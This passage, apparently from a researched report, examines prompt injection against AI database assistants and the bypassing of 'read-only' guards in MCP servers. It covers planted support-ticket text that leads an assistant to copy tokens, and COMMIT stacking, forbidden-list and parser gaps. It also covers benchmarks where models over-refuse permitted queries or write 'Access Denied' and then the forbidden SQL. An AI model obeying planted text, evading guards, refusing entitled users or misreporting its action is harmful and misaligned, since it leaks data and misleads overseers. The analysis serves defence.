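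That role was the service role, which Supabase intends for trusted server code and which row-level security does not restrict. General Analysis therefore wrote that the assistant's access bypassed row-level security. Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), disputes the word "bypassed". It maintains that the database still enforces its policies in full, and that an MCP server may operate at a higher privilege, as this one did. Both descriptions fit the facts. The server used a role that the policies do not cover, so the tokens leaked without the server defeating any policy.

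Row-level security did apply in the last step, and it worked as designed. The tokens were now in a message in the customer's own ticket, which he was entitled to read. According to Tansive, he could then copy the tokens and delete the message. A row-level policy controls who may see a row, regardless of where its contents came from. Even a strict policy on the token table cannot protect a copy that a more privileged program has placed in another table.

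The customer had to know the name of the token table and that staff read tickets through an assistant with broad rights. On the job site, an attacker could ask the chatbot for the schema, but the customer never talks to the assistant. This is an obstacle, though probably not a large one. Supabase's server offers a tool that lists the tables, so he could presumably use a planted message to have the assistant look for those that seem to hold secrets.

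Attackers used stored text in a similar way before language models. In stored cross-site scripting, a customer puts JavaScript in a support ticket. The public pages display it harmlessly, but a carelessly built staff page runs it. The script then acts with the rights of the logged-in staff member, so the attacker gains most when that person has wide access. Web developers can stop the script by escaping the characters that mark it as code. Escaping does not stop the message to the assistant, because it is written in ordinary English, like the genuine complaints around it, and contains no such characters.

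Any column that outsiders fill in could hold the planted text, so the attack doesn't require a support desk either. For example, a developer who asks for yesterday's largest orders may also retrieve a delivery note that a buyer wrote.

The demonstration shows that a leak of this kind was possible, but not how often, if ever, one had occurred. Some accounts make it sound like a breach. *When AI Has Root*, published by Pomerium, which sells access controls for MCP servers, refers to a "data leak" in its subtitle. Supabase stated on 16 September 2025 that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through MCP. Supabase had an obvious interest in saying so, and such a leak would be hard to notice because the queries come from an authorised tool under an authorised role.

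### Three conditions on one connection

Willison coined the term prompt injection, naming it after SQL injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), published a few weeks before the demonstration, lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can control, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an assistant that has all three into handing over the data. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the assistant then has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions, or cannot send the data outside the user's conversation.

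Developers can easily overlook the ways stolen data can leave a system. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible route, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click, because the request can carry the data. He argues that MCP makes the problem worse by encouraging people to combine tools from different sources. A vendor can check its own server but doesn't control which other servers the user runs alongside it.

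The attack needed only Supabase's server, which gave the assistant access to private data in the token table and untrusted text in the ticket thread. The assistant could also add rows to that thread, which let it pass data to the customer. It wrote the tokens into the thread, and the customer read them through the application's normal pages. A firewall that watched for unusual outgoing connections would have had nothing to block, because the assistant never contacted an outside address.

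Many application databases likewise store text written by customers alongside data the company wants to keep private, and the application shows some of the tables to customers. An assistant with broad rights to read and write such a database has all three capabilities. Willison found the same combination in GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues filed by anyone, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that revealed what it had read.

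The three conditions describe only theft. To destroy or falsify records, an attacker needs a model that reads untrusted text and has write access to the database, as the hidden email change on the job site showed. Even if a company moved every secret out of its database, a planted message could still lead the model to delete the tables.

### Supabase's response

In Supabase's first public response, an engineer who works on the MCP server complained that General Analysis had neither followed the company's process for reporting vulnerabilities nor answered its messages. Private reporting normally gives a vendor time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it, but it is unclear how much that mattered here, because Supabase had no complete repair to offer. The engineer described the company's changes as mitigations and prompt injection as generally unsolved. A co-founder of General Analysis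 agreed that the vulnerability was not strictly Supabase's responsibility, and blamed a combination of untrusted data in the prompt, models that cannot tell instructions from data, and an assistant with too much access.

The change that most directly addressed the demonstration was a warning to the model. The server now places each query result between two markers and tells the model not to follow any commands between them. The markers contain a random identifier, so an attacker cannot type the closing marker into a ticket in advance. This improves on LangChain's form, whose field labels anyone could imitate. The engineer said in July 2025 that the published attack had stopped working after the change, even with less capable models.

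But the warning is only more text for the model to read, and the attacker can keep rewording the planted instructions. Supabase conceded in September that the warnings reduced the risk without eliminating it, and said the same of its experiments with models that classify dangerous content. Vendors often advertise that their guardrails catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. All four of the newer models that Wang and colleagues tested still ran some planted SQL, though on a different agent without Supabase's warnings.

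Read-only mode runs SQL as a PostgreSQL user that cannot write, according to Supabase's setup instructions as of July 2026. It also disables the server's other tools for making changes, such as altering tables or deploying code. In the demonstration, the assistant would still have read the ticket and the tokens, but the database would have rejected the new message even if the customer had persuaded the model to add it. Because the restriction applies to the database user, it is sturdier than the checks some other vendors ran in code outside the database.

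Read-only mode does not restrict what the assistant can read. Supabase says the read-only user cannot write and mentions no limit on its read access. The tokens can still enter the assistant's conversation, and an attacker can then extract them by any other available route, such as a second MCP server that sends email or fetches web pages. Planted text can also still make the assistant give the developer false information. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode. Willison credited the company with recommending the mode but thought the remaining risk was enormous.

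Developers can also miss the read-only setting, which takes effect only as a parameter in the server's address. Supabase recommends it, and the addresses that its dashboard and documentation generate include it. But the sample configuration near the top of the setup instructions uses the address without any parameters. A developer who copies the sample gives the assistant write access to every project in the organisation rather than just one.

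A second parameter, project scoping, restricts the server to a single project. This would stop a message planted in a side project from triggering queries against the company's main product. It would not have helped here because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database. Supabase also lets developers switch off groups of tools, but the attack used only the tool that runs SQL, which the assistant needed to fetch the tickets.

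The developer could have stopped the attack by rejecting the tool calls. Most MCP clients, including Cursor, ask the user to accept each call before it runs. The developer would have seen a request to read the token table, then a request to write to the ticket thread, and had asked for neither. Supabase recommends keeping approval switched on, but warns that users tire of it and that a client may leave part of a call off screen. Legitimate and malicious requests also use the same tool, so the developer can recognise the attack only by reading the SQL, and someone who uses an assistant to avoid writing SQL may not read it carefully.

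In its September reply, Supabase goes further and tells developers never to connect AI agents directly to production data, the live database that real customers use. The reply's author admits first wanting to dispute General Analysis's setup, which no security team would have approved. But many people now build software alone, largely by prompting a model, and develop directly on the live database because they have no other. Supabase recommends a separate development database with invented or disguised records. An agent may still follow planted instructions there, but the database contains no real secrets for it to leak.

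Supabase's strongest recommendation is to connect its server to a development database instead of real data. It is also the recommendation that most limits what developers can do. The developer in the demonstration wanted to see the latest tickets from real customers, which a development database doesn't contain. In effect, Supabase advises against using its server for that task. In its documentation as of May 2026, Supabase makes an exception for people who must connect to real data and tells them to use read-only mode. It also tells developers not to give the server to their own customers, because it operates with a developer's permissions.

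Willison had urged the company to warn users much more explicitly about prompt injection. Its documentation now does so, with the example of a support ticket that makes Cursor copy a sensitive table into a reply. The documentation also says that the warnings around query results are "not foolproof".

Narrower rights would address the cause more directly. In September 2025 Supabase planned access tokens that would limit an assistant to particular tools and data. It also planned an MCP server that would apply an application's existing permissions and row-level security policies. This server would be built on PostgREST, a program that makes a database accessible over the web. By July 2026 the company listed a PostgREST server for connecting an application's own users. Work on the narrower tokens had progressed less. In May 2026 a developer who registered a client by hand still had to grant it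 every available permission, including write access.

The developer of Tansive, an open-source system for controlling what AI agents may do, tried to fill this gap. Tansive parses each query before it reaches Supabase's server and checks which tables and operations the current session may use. A support engineer's session can use the tickets and messages but not the tokens. An operations engineer's session can read the tokens, but the rules are meant to keep it from reading anything customers wrote. No single session should therefore read both the tokens and hostile text from a customer, so there is no need to lower an assistant's rights after it has read something suspicious.

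The evidence for this defence is the developer's own replay of the attack, in which Tansive rejected the query for the tokens. The published configuration also appears to have a gap, because it bars the operations session from reading the messages table but allows it full use of the tickets table, where a customer may well have typed a subject line or a description. Tansive's developer acknowledges that ordinary PostgreSQL roles could enforce similar restrictions, but chose a separate program because it also works for tools other than databases.

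### An SQL injection in the same company's dashboard

An outsider could also reach high rights in Supabase without any language model. Supabase Studio is the web dashboard through which developers manage their projects, and its table editor shows the rows of a table and lets the user filter them. The editor stores the filter in the page's address, so that opening a link brings up the same view. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P*, a vulnerability report that the AI company published in August 2026, describes how an attacker could put SQL in such a link:

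1. The editor reads the filter from the address and separates it into a column, an operator and a value. It does not check the value.
2. A function normally escapes the value, but it made an exception for anything shaped like a PostgreSQL array, which is a list of values in brackets. It returned such text unchanged.
3. The editor concatenated the text into the query's condition. An attacker who gave his input the outward shape of an array could therefore include SQL of his own, just as the attacker at the login form did with a quotation mark.
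4. Studio sent the result to a service that accepts several statements at once and runs them through the dashboard's connection, under the service role.

The editor fetches a table's rows as soon as the page loads, so the victim only had to open the link while logged in. The attacker needed the project's reference code and the number that identifies the table, which Anthropic considers easy to guess. With those he could read data, alter tables or create new database roles. Two Studio features might have interfered but didn't. Studio first requested the query's execution plan, but this step ignored errors and could not block additional statements. Studio also had a function for running queries under a less privileged role, but it did nothing by default.

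Anthropic's security team used Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's language models, to find the flaw by analysing the source code. At the time of the report, the team had not reproduced the attack on a running system. The model assigned the severity rating of "high", and the report includes no rating from Supabase. These are reasons for some caution, although the path from the link to the database is specific enough for a programmer to check line by line.

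Supabase has fixed the flaw. Anthropic says that the patch was made on 3 May 2026 and that it contacted the company on 4 May, so Supabase may already have been working on the problem. Anthropic published the report on 17 August.

Anthropic suggested that Supabase either delete the exception for arrays or escape each array element separately, which would have closed this hole with a few lines of code. The change that Anthropic lists as the actual fix is much broader and makes similar holes less likely. It uses a distinct data type for pieces of SQL that the program has assembled safely, which helps programming tools catch an ordinary string in the wrong place. It also rewrites code in several files, including the screen for editing row-level security policies, where Studio had been putting quotation marks around names by hand.

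The link and the ticket both let an outsider act through the service role, and both relied on an authorised person doing something routine. With the link, a programmer could find where a value became part of a query and escape it, so that the database would treat any SQL the attacker wrote as a filter value. With the ticket, the MCP server ran the SQL it received, the database applied the role's rights, and the assistant had to read the ticket to answer the developer's question. Supabase can restrict what the assistant can do afterwards, but there is no function it could correct to keep the ticket's text from influencing the next query.

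## Read-only database tools that could be made to write

Supabase's read-only mode relies on a database user that cannot write. Some other MCP servers for databases also offer a read-only mode but connect under a role that can write. They depend on a read-only guard, which is code outside the database meant to stop generated queries from changing anything.

If the guard fails, anyone who can influence the model's queries gains the database role's write permissions. That could be a visitor typing into a chatbot or a customer who planted text in a record. Stacked queries and odd spellings of SQL, both much older than language models, are often enough to get past these guards.

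### A transaction that the query could end

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, an example for other developers to build on, let a model list tables, inspect their columns and run queries. It didn't examine the SQL at all. As Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains, it relied on PostgreSQL to refuse writes, and sent the database three messages for each query:

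```
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY
[the SQL that the model wrote]
ROLLBACK
```

The opening message starts a transaction in which PostgreSQL rejects writes. The closing message ends the transaction and undoes any uncommitted changes. If the model's SQL is a single command to delete every table, PostgreSQL returns an error and deletes nothing.

But the server sent the model's SQL in a form that may contain several statements, and a COMMIT among them ends the open transaction. An attacker therefore needs the model to send a COMMIT with the forbidden command after it:

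1. The server opens the read-only transaction.
2. PostgreSQL runs the COMMIT, which closes the transaction.
3. PostgreSQL runs the deletion as an ordinary statement, with all the rights of the connection's role.
4. The server sends its ROLLBACK. PostgreSQL answers with a warning that no transaction is in progress, but the tables have already gone.

In Datadog's example, the attacker is an ordinary user of a chatbot that consults a knowledge database. He says he is preparing a migration and asks the chatbot to run the two statements exactly as written. He has no database account, and the chatbot's owner meant to give him only answers, so the deletion is a vertical privilege escalation.

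Datadog published a working demonstration but no figures on how often a model would relay such a request. Many models might refuse one that mentions deletion so openly, but newer models often ran the SQL that Wang and colleagues planted, so an owner could hardly rely on refusal. The guard was meant to stop requests that the model does not refuse.

The flaw was in the server's first release, on 19 November 2024. Eight days later a security researcher reported it through HackerOne, a service that passes vulnerability reports to companies. Datadog, unaware of that report, sent its own with a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April Datadog gave the patch to Zed Industries, which maintains a separate copy of the server and released a fixed version the same day. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report. It archived the server that day, along with others it considered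 unready for production.

The vulnerable package remained available after its source code was archived. When Datadog published its study on 21 August 2025, the fix had still not been published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, or Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run software. Datadog reported 21,000 weekly downloads from npm (20,000 elsewhere in the same post) and 1,000 from Docker Hub. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the server was clearly still in use after its maintainers had stopped maintaining it.

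### A prepared statement with no values

Datadog's patch makes the server send the model's SQL as a prepared statement. The Parse message that creates a prepared statement can contain only one SQL statement, so PostgreSQL rejects a string containing a COMMIT and a second command before running either.

In the prepared statement that protected the login form, the developer fixed the structure of the query, and the user's input was added later as a value. In the patched server, the model still writes the whole query and the list of values is empty, so nothing separates data from commands. A query for every customer's email address still runs if the role may read that table.

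The patch does protect the order of the server's own three messages. The model can still send a lone COMMIT and close the transaction, but no second command can follow it in the same call, and the next call opens a new read-only transaction, which is enough to restore the read-only restriction. The patch could not do more without changing the tool's purpose. Datadog Security Labs points out that a conventional application that ran any SQL its users supplied would be considered vulnerable for that reason alone, but people who build agents often want a tool this open-ended.

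Some MCP servers have also had classical SQL injection vulnerabilities, which the old remedies fully fix. Trend Micro found one in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, another database system. Anthropic archived that server on 29 May 2025 as well, after people had forked or copied its repository more than 5,000 times.

Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, found another flaw in the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for fast analysis. The server's query tool takes the SQL and a database name as separate arguments. The server put the unchecked name in front of the SQL, so an attacker could supply entire statements as the "name". The server's validator then checked only the first part of the combined text. A fixed list of permitted names, as OWASP recommends, would have prevented this.

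The Doris server had another flaw, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-58337, that let a user with a read-only account make changes. Apache advised operators to upgrade to version 0.6.0 to fix it. Akamai lists version 0.6 among those open to the injection through the database name, so an operator who followed the advice promptly was still vulnerable until Apache issued another patch on 30 December 2025.

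### Settings that outlive a query

The patched Postgres server also closes its database connection after each call, which addresses a problem that giving the role fewer rights would not have solved.

PostgreSQL keeps settings for each connection, such as how long a statement may run before the database cancels it. A role can change most of these settings for its own connection without any special grant. The original server reused connections from a pool, so a setting that one call changed could still apply to the next.

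Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this with the time limit. The attacker's SQL ends the read-only transaction and then sets the limit to one millisecond. Any later query on that connection fails if it takes longer, even if it comes from another user. The limit lasts until the pool discards the connection, which by default happens after ten seconds without use, so on a busy server it could last all day.

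This attack would fail without the COMMIT, because PostgreSQL undoes a change of setting when its transaction rolls back. Forbidding a second statement would therefore have stopped Datadog's example. Closing the connection after each call is a broader precaution, since it discards any state a query leaves behind. But the server must then log in again for every call, and connection pools exist to avoid that delay.

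A one-millisecond limit disrupts the service but reveals nothing. A leftover setting can expose data, however, if an application uses it to tell the database who is logged in. In such an application, all users share a database role, so the application puts the current customer's ID in a setting, and the row-level security policies compare each row with that ID.

Vivek (2026) writes in *MCP Servers for SQL* that confusing two forms of PostgreSQL's SET command is the most common mistake his company, Draxlr, sees in keeping customers' data apart. Draxlr sells dashboards built on customers' databases. A plain SET lasts until the connection closes, while SET LOCAL lasts only until the transaction ends. Some programs that manage connection pools give a connection to a different request after every transaction, so a plain SET can leave the previous customer's ID in place when another customer's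 request runs.

SET LOCAL removes the leftover ID, but it doesn't stop a query from changing the ID during the transaction. PostgreSQL lets any role change a custom setting like this one, and its set_config function can do so from inside a SELECT. An attacker who knew the setting's name could try to get the model to call that function with another customer's ID. The row-level policies would then use the false ID directly, whereas the attacker on the job site who typed that he was user 2 had to deceive the model.

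### Checks on how a query begins

Many guards inspect the text of a query before passing it on, and the simplest accept anything that begins with SELECT. The read_query tool in ExecuteAutomation's database server did this. It removed leading spaces, converted the query to lower case and checked the first six letters. *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of flaws in open-source software, records the resulting flaw as CVE-2025-59333. Liran Tal, who reported it, noted that a second statement could follow the SELECT because the tool used the same PostgreSQL library as Anthropic's server.

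Tal also got past the guard with single SELECT statements. A SELECT can call the application's own functions, which may update a table, or PostgreSQL functions that perform administrative work. Tal started a slow query, used read_query to find its process number in PostgreSQL's list of current activity, and then sent another SELECT through the tool to call a function that terminated it.

That activity list can also show the text of other people's queries, which may contain private data. PostgreSQL restricts both the list and the function that ends connections, but a role can normally see and end connections that run under the same role. An attacker could therefore disrupt the main application if it shares a role with the MCP server. The advisory gives a severity of 8.1 out of 10 and lists no fixed version.

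Node.js Security, a site about secure programming, found the same mistaken assumption about single statements in a server from the database company Xata. The server's maintainers removed its code instead of fixing it. The site's *How to Bypass Access Control in PostgreSQL in Simple PSQL MCP Server* describes how functions bypassed another server's filter on the query text.

A flaw in a server for Apache Pinot, a database for live analytics, received the most severe rating, the maximum of 10. Akamai found that the server accepted any query beginning with SELECT and required no login when its owner made it available over a network. Akamai warns of a full takeover of the database, but its post demonstrates in detail only that a stranger could query any table. The maintainers later added a login option, which keeps strangers out but leaves the weak query check in place for everyone who logs in.

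### Lists of forbidden words

Because a query's first word proves little, a developer may also check the query against a list of forbidden words. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, combined the two checks in an MCP tool for read-only queries. The tool converted the query to capitals, rejected it if it contained any fragment on the list, and otherwise accepted it if it began with a permitted word.

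In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki describes sending this tool a trivial SELECT followed by a command to rename a table. The renaming command was not on the list. MySQL normally refuses several statements in one string, but ProxySQL had enabled the option that allows them, so the database ran both.

The tool returned only the result of the SELECT, so Sawicki had to look in the database to confirm that the table had a new name. Someone watching only the tool's output would have seen an ordinary read, although the next query failed with an error because ProxySQL had never collected the second result. He reproduced this with three official releases. The list also lacked commands that lock tables, change settings or end other connections.

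The attacker had to reach ProxySQL's MCP endpoint, which some installations might leave without a password. Sources differ on which versions are vulnerable. Sawicki lists 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 as vulnerable and 4.0.9 as repaired, while OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* lists 3.0.0 to 3.0.8.

The AWS Labs server for PostgreSQL, open-source software from Amazon's cloud division, had a longer list with subtler gaps. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin of 4 September, states that versions before 1.1.7 could let someone without an account modify data despite read-only mode. The attacker places SQL in content that an authorised user then submits through the server, so this is another route for stored prompt injection.

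AWS says only that the list was incomplete. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, from a company that makes security software for AI agents, compared the code before and after the repair and found several omissions:

- The list contained SET, but only as a separate word. It did not match set_config, the function that changes the same settings.
- PostgreSQL accepts names in double quotation marks, and some functions on the list got through when an attacker wrote them that way.
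- The list did not cover a family of functions that make the database connect to other servers. An attacker could use them to reach internal addresses that are closed to the outside, including the one from which a cloud machine collects information about itself.

HOL's suggestion that an attacker could have used set_config to turn off row-level security seems overstated. When a session turns off PostgreSQL's row_security setting, a query that a policy would have filtered fails with an error, so only a role that was already exempt can read the hidden rows. Changing a setting that holds a customer's ID, as described above, would be more dangerous.

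Version 1.1.7 had been available since 25 June, more than two months before the bulletin. HOL does not claim that anyone had exploited the flaw.

On 9 September, AWS published a second bulletin about the same versions, *CVE-2026-87911* (2026). PostgreSQL's COPY command can export a table's rows, and one variant passes them to a program on the machine where the database runs. The server's read-only check allowed this variant. Exporting rows changes no table, but an attacker could choose the program and so run operating-system commands on that machine.

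This worked only if the owner ran PostgreSQL on their own machine and had connected the server as a superuser or as a role granted the right to run programs. PostgreSQL refuses the command from any other role, so the same planted text sent to the same version of the server could have given an attacker control of a machine at one company and caused only an error message at another.

Both bulletins recommend a role with only the rights it needs as the "strongest control" and treat the list as an additional layer. In AWS's server for MySQL, attackers could get a forbidden statement past the check by putting SQL comments inside it. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) is blunter than the two bulletins, calling the read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and saying that the effective boundary is what the database permits the configured user to do. Users could reasonably have expected more protection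 from a mode named "read-only".

### Parsers that left part of the query unchecked

A parser breaks a query down into a tree of its parts, much as the database does. It can count the statements and identify the type of each, regardless of comments or odd spacing. LangShield's query check worked this way. Parsing is a considerable improvement on matching words, but it protects only against what the developer's code looks for in the tree.

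Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, used a parser to accept only SELECT statements, but it checked for dangerous functions by searching the raw query text for their names. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026), its patterns matched a name only if an opening bracket came straight after it. PostgreSQL also accepts a name in quotation marks or with a comment before the bracket. An attacker could call a file-reading function in one of these forms, and the parser would correctly report a SELECT while the patterns found nothing.

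Postgres MCP Pro avoided that mistake. In its restricted mode, it ran queries in read-only transactions and checked function names in the parse tree against a list of permitted ones, so it would reject any function the developer had not thought of. But in SQL, a function call can appear among the columns a query returns or in the FROM clause, where the database treats the function's output as a table. The parser represents these as different kinds of node, and OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) records that the server did not check names in the FROM clause. An attacker could therefore run a blocked file-reading function by moving it from the columns to the FROM clause. The read-only transaction did not prevent this, because reading a file does not write to the database.

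The flaw affects all versions of Postgres MCP Pro up to 0.3.0. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* credits George Chen with discovering the flaw and rates it 9.2 out of 10. Callahan (2026), in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security*, reported on 5 September that Chen had disclosed it to the project on 6 June and that a proposed fix was still awaiting review. The score applies to a badly configured database, because PostgreSQL reserves its file-reading functions for superusers unless an administrator grants them to someone else. Under an ordinary role, the attack ends in an error.

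A parser-based guard can also misidentify the type of a statement. PostgreSQL allows a WITH clause before a SELECT, and that clause can contain a DELETE that passes the deleted rows to the SELECT. The outermost statement is still a SELECT, so a guard has to examine every branch of the parse tree to find the deletion.

### How widespread the flaws are

In *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, a conference talk given in German on 24 September, Hildebrand (2026) examined 19 database servers described as read-only. He found flaws in 18 of them and needed no more than 30 minutes for each, which suggests that the flaws were not hard to find. As an example of the possible damage, he describes an attacker using a customer-service chatbot to change product prices or users' passwords. The summary of the talk leaves out how he picked the 19 servers, so the proportion may not hold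 for such servers in general.

Vivek describes a series that Hildebrand published in July 2026 on 14 servers, including the official one for MariaDB. By his account, the flaws fell into three groups: incomplete lists of forbidden commands, checks that missed a second statement or a WITH clause, and tool arguments that the server concatenated into its SQL. The gaps in the lists included the SET command, which on some databases can change a user's password. On PostgreSQL, at least one combination of flaws let an attacker run code on the database machine. Vivek's company sells a hosted alternative, and his article misdates the Datadog study by eight months, so the details deserve some caution. However, the three groups match the flaws that other researchers reported independently.

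Akamai's survey was broader than Hildebrand's but produced fewer findings. Its researchers used an automated, AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers of all kinds and reported vulnerabilities in three projects, which they call representative of a wider problem. One of the three, a server from Alibaba, revealed table structures to anyone who could connect, and Alibaba declined to change it. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because Hildebrand examined only database servers that claimed to be read-only.

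### What each guard can miss

| Guard | What it checks | What it can miss | Where this happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix check | The first word of the query | A second statement; a function with side effects inside a SELECT | ExecuteAutomation's server |
| Forbidden list | Words or fragments anywhere in the text | Any command or function not on the list; unusual spellings of those that are | ProxySQL; both AWS Labs servers |
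| Parser | The structure of the query | Parts of the tree that the developer's code does not inspect; harmful functions that it permits | Postgres MCP Pro; Langroid |
| Restricted database role | The role's rights, as the database runs the statement | Misuse of anything the role may read, call or set | Changing the time limit on a shared connection |

Code that examines a query in advance has to predict what the database will do with it. The same PostgreSQL command can be written in many ways, and an attacker needs only one that the developer did not foresee. A restricted role removes the need for prediction because the database checks the role's rights after interpreting the statement, so quotation marks and comments cannot disguise a deletion.

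If the role could only read a few tables, most of the attacks in this section would fail even without a guard. PostgreSQL would not delete the tables after the COMMIT, run the operating-system command, or open the file, and MySQL would not rename the table.

Functions are the main complication with a restricted role. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's rights, so one that updates a table would fail under this role. But a developer can define a function to run with its owner's rights, and by default every role may call a new function. An attacker could then use such a function to write through a role that has no right to write. The owner can withdraw the right to call these functions. A parser with a complete list of permitted functions would also catch the call, which is a good reason to keep one in front of a restricted role.

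As on the job site, a read-only role may still have access to too much data. If a shop's chatbot can read every order, a customer can ask for a stranger's order, and the chatbot can retrieve it with a single plain SELECT, which passes all four guards.

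## Models told to enforce access rules themselves

Some developers rely on the model to enforce access rules, stating in the prompt who the user is and what data they may see. On the job site, a visitor got past such a rule by claiming to be someone else. A model can also misjudge the rule when an honest user asks an ordinary question. If a clerk asks for a figure that only managers may see, and the model writes the query, the database will run it as long as the chatbot's own role is allowed to read that figure. The clerk then gets unauthorized data without attempting an attack.

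Organisations usually write such rules as role-based access control, which attaches permissions to a job, such as sales analyst, and assigns people to jobs. Two studies measured how well models follow these rules when given them as text. Both took their questions from standard text-to-SQL tests and included no adversarial users, so the models' errors were not caused by attacks.

### Four roles for every database

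*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) uses Spider and BIRD, two collections of databases that come with questions and correct SQL answers. BIRD's databases are larger and closer to those of real companies. The study gave each of the 233 databases four roles. The first could read everything, the second only some of the tables, and the third only some columns of each table. The fourth could see little more than a few harmless tables and some totals. Random sampling decided which tables and columns a role could see, and PostgreSQL GRANT statements recorded these permissions. For each role, a program then labelled a question as permitted if the role could see everything the answer required, and as forbidden otherwise. This produced about 55,000 cases.

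The four models are small or old by today's standards. In the one-step design, a single model read the question, the schema and the policy, then wrote either a query or a refusal. In the two-step design, the first model wrote a query without seeing the policy, and GPT-4o-mini then checked that query against the policy. Each cell below gives the share of forbidden questions that the system failed to refuse, followed by the share of its refusals that were mistaken.

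| Model writing the query | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29%, 9% | 14%, 11% | 24%, 35% | 5%, 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 8%, 24% | 13%, 10% | 6%, 36% | 5%, 23% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 42%, 7% | 12%, 13% | 17%, 49% | 7%, 23% |
| Mistral (7B) | 44%, 36% | 16%, 9% | 39%, 50% | 13%, 23% |

These figures are for prompts without worked examples. The separate check helped in most cases, probably because a finished query names its tables and columns, so the model doesn't have to infer them from a question in English. But the check still missed at least 5% of forbidden questions, and on BIRD nearly a quarter of its refusals were wrong. The choice of checker also mattered. With Llama or Mistral as the checker on Spider, the system caught 93% to 96% of forbidden queries, but about half of its refusals blocked someone entitled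 to an answer.

Adding worked examples to the prompt had mixed effects in the one-step design and made the two-step design worse in every case. Asking the models to reason before deciding helped. Without that request, F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the two kinds of error, fell from 0.83 to 0.74 for the best one-step system and from 0.88 to 0.80 for the GPT-4o-mini pair.

A fine-tuned Mistral had the best result on Spider, 0.93, but reached only 0.66 on BIRD, which it had not trained on. Long policies were a problem for every design. The GPT-4o-mini pair's F1 was 0.90 on policies averaging 2,700 characters and 0.69 on those averaging 22,700. The paper also reports that this pair wrongly permitted 33% of forbidden queries under the long policies, but the same row of results lists 97% as refused. These two figures contradict each other, so the decline in F1 is safer to rely on than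 the 33%.

Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. This would be dangerous in a real application, because a person reading the reply would see a refusal, but a program that searches it for SQL might run the query.

### Roles that match real jobs

Because Klisura and colleagues sampled the permissions at random, a role could lose access to a harmless column and keep a sensitive one. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tried to write policies a company might have. For each of 53 databases, a language model inferred from the schema what the database was for, proposed suitable jobs, and listed the columns each job could read or change. Four people with database experience reviewed each set of roles, which needed three approvals. They accepted 28 sets at first and 16 after one revision, and rewrote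 the other nine themselves. Fei and Yang also added broad operator roles with randomly chosen gaps in their access, which account for about two-fifths of the cases.

The databases came from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, a harder collection that imitates business systems and includes requests to change data. Pairing each question with the roles for its database produced 21,502 cases. A program parsed the correct SQL for each question and compared the columns in that SQL with the role's policy. The study tested 13 models, all with the same prompt and no examples.

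A violation was a query written in answer to a forbidden question, or one that used a forbidden column to answer a permitted question. An over-refusal was a refusal of a permitted question. Each cell gives violations, then over-refusals, both as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6, 2.0 | 10.5, 0.7 | 17.8, 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9, 3.0 | 7.7, 1.8 | 13.3, 8.6 |
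| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 2.1, 2.4 | 8.8, 1.4 | 26.8, 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9, 2.1 | 21.2, 0.9 | 35.3, 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0, 10.4 | 29.7, 5.1 | 25.4, 12.2 |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7, 0.1 | 65.1, 0.1 | 82.0, 0.3 |

The percentages depend on the share of forbidden questions in each collection, which is 47% in Spider, 65% in BIRD and 76% in LiveSQLBench. Snowflake's model, trained specifically to write SQL, answered practically everything, so its violation rate is close to the share of questions it should have refused. The over-refusal figures look small because they are percentages of all questions, including the forbidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure on LiveSQLBench is 8.6%, but only about a quarter of the questions there were permitted, so it wrongly refused roughly a third of them.

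The violation rate also overstates how much data would leak. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in 1,534 questions, but only 69 of these used a column that the role was forbidden to read. Nearly all the others substituted permitted columns that could not answer the question. For example, a user who asks for average salaries and receives average job grades may believe a wrong answer, but has gained no forbidden data. The share of violations that used a forbidden column varies considerably between models, and was almost two-thirds for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

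Violations became more common as queries joined more tables. The study also tested rules about rows, the kind that would let a shop's customers see only their own orders, on a small set of 298 cases from five databases. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2% of the cases and wrongly refused 9.2%, while DeepSeek's non-reasoning model broke them in half of the cases.

### Hidden columns, examples and training

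To reduce violations, Fei and Yang left forbidden columns out of the schema they gave to five models on BIRD. Violations by DeepSeek's non-reasoning model fell from 50% of questions to 40%, and its queries that would have returned exactly the forbidden answer fell from 329 to 54. But GPT-5-mini's violations rose from 13% to 27%. Without the column, the prompt contained less evidence that the question was forbidden, and the model usually built an answer from the remaining columns.

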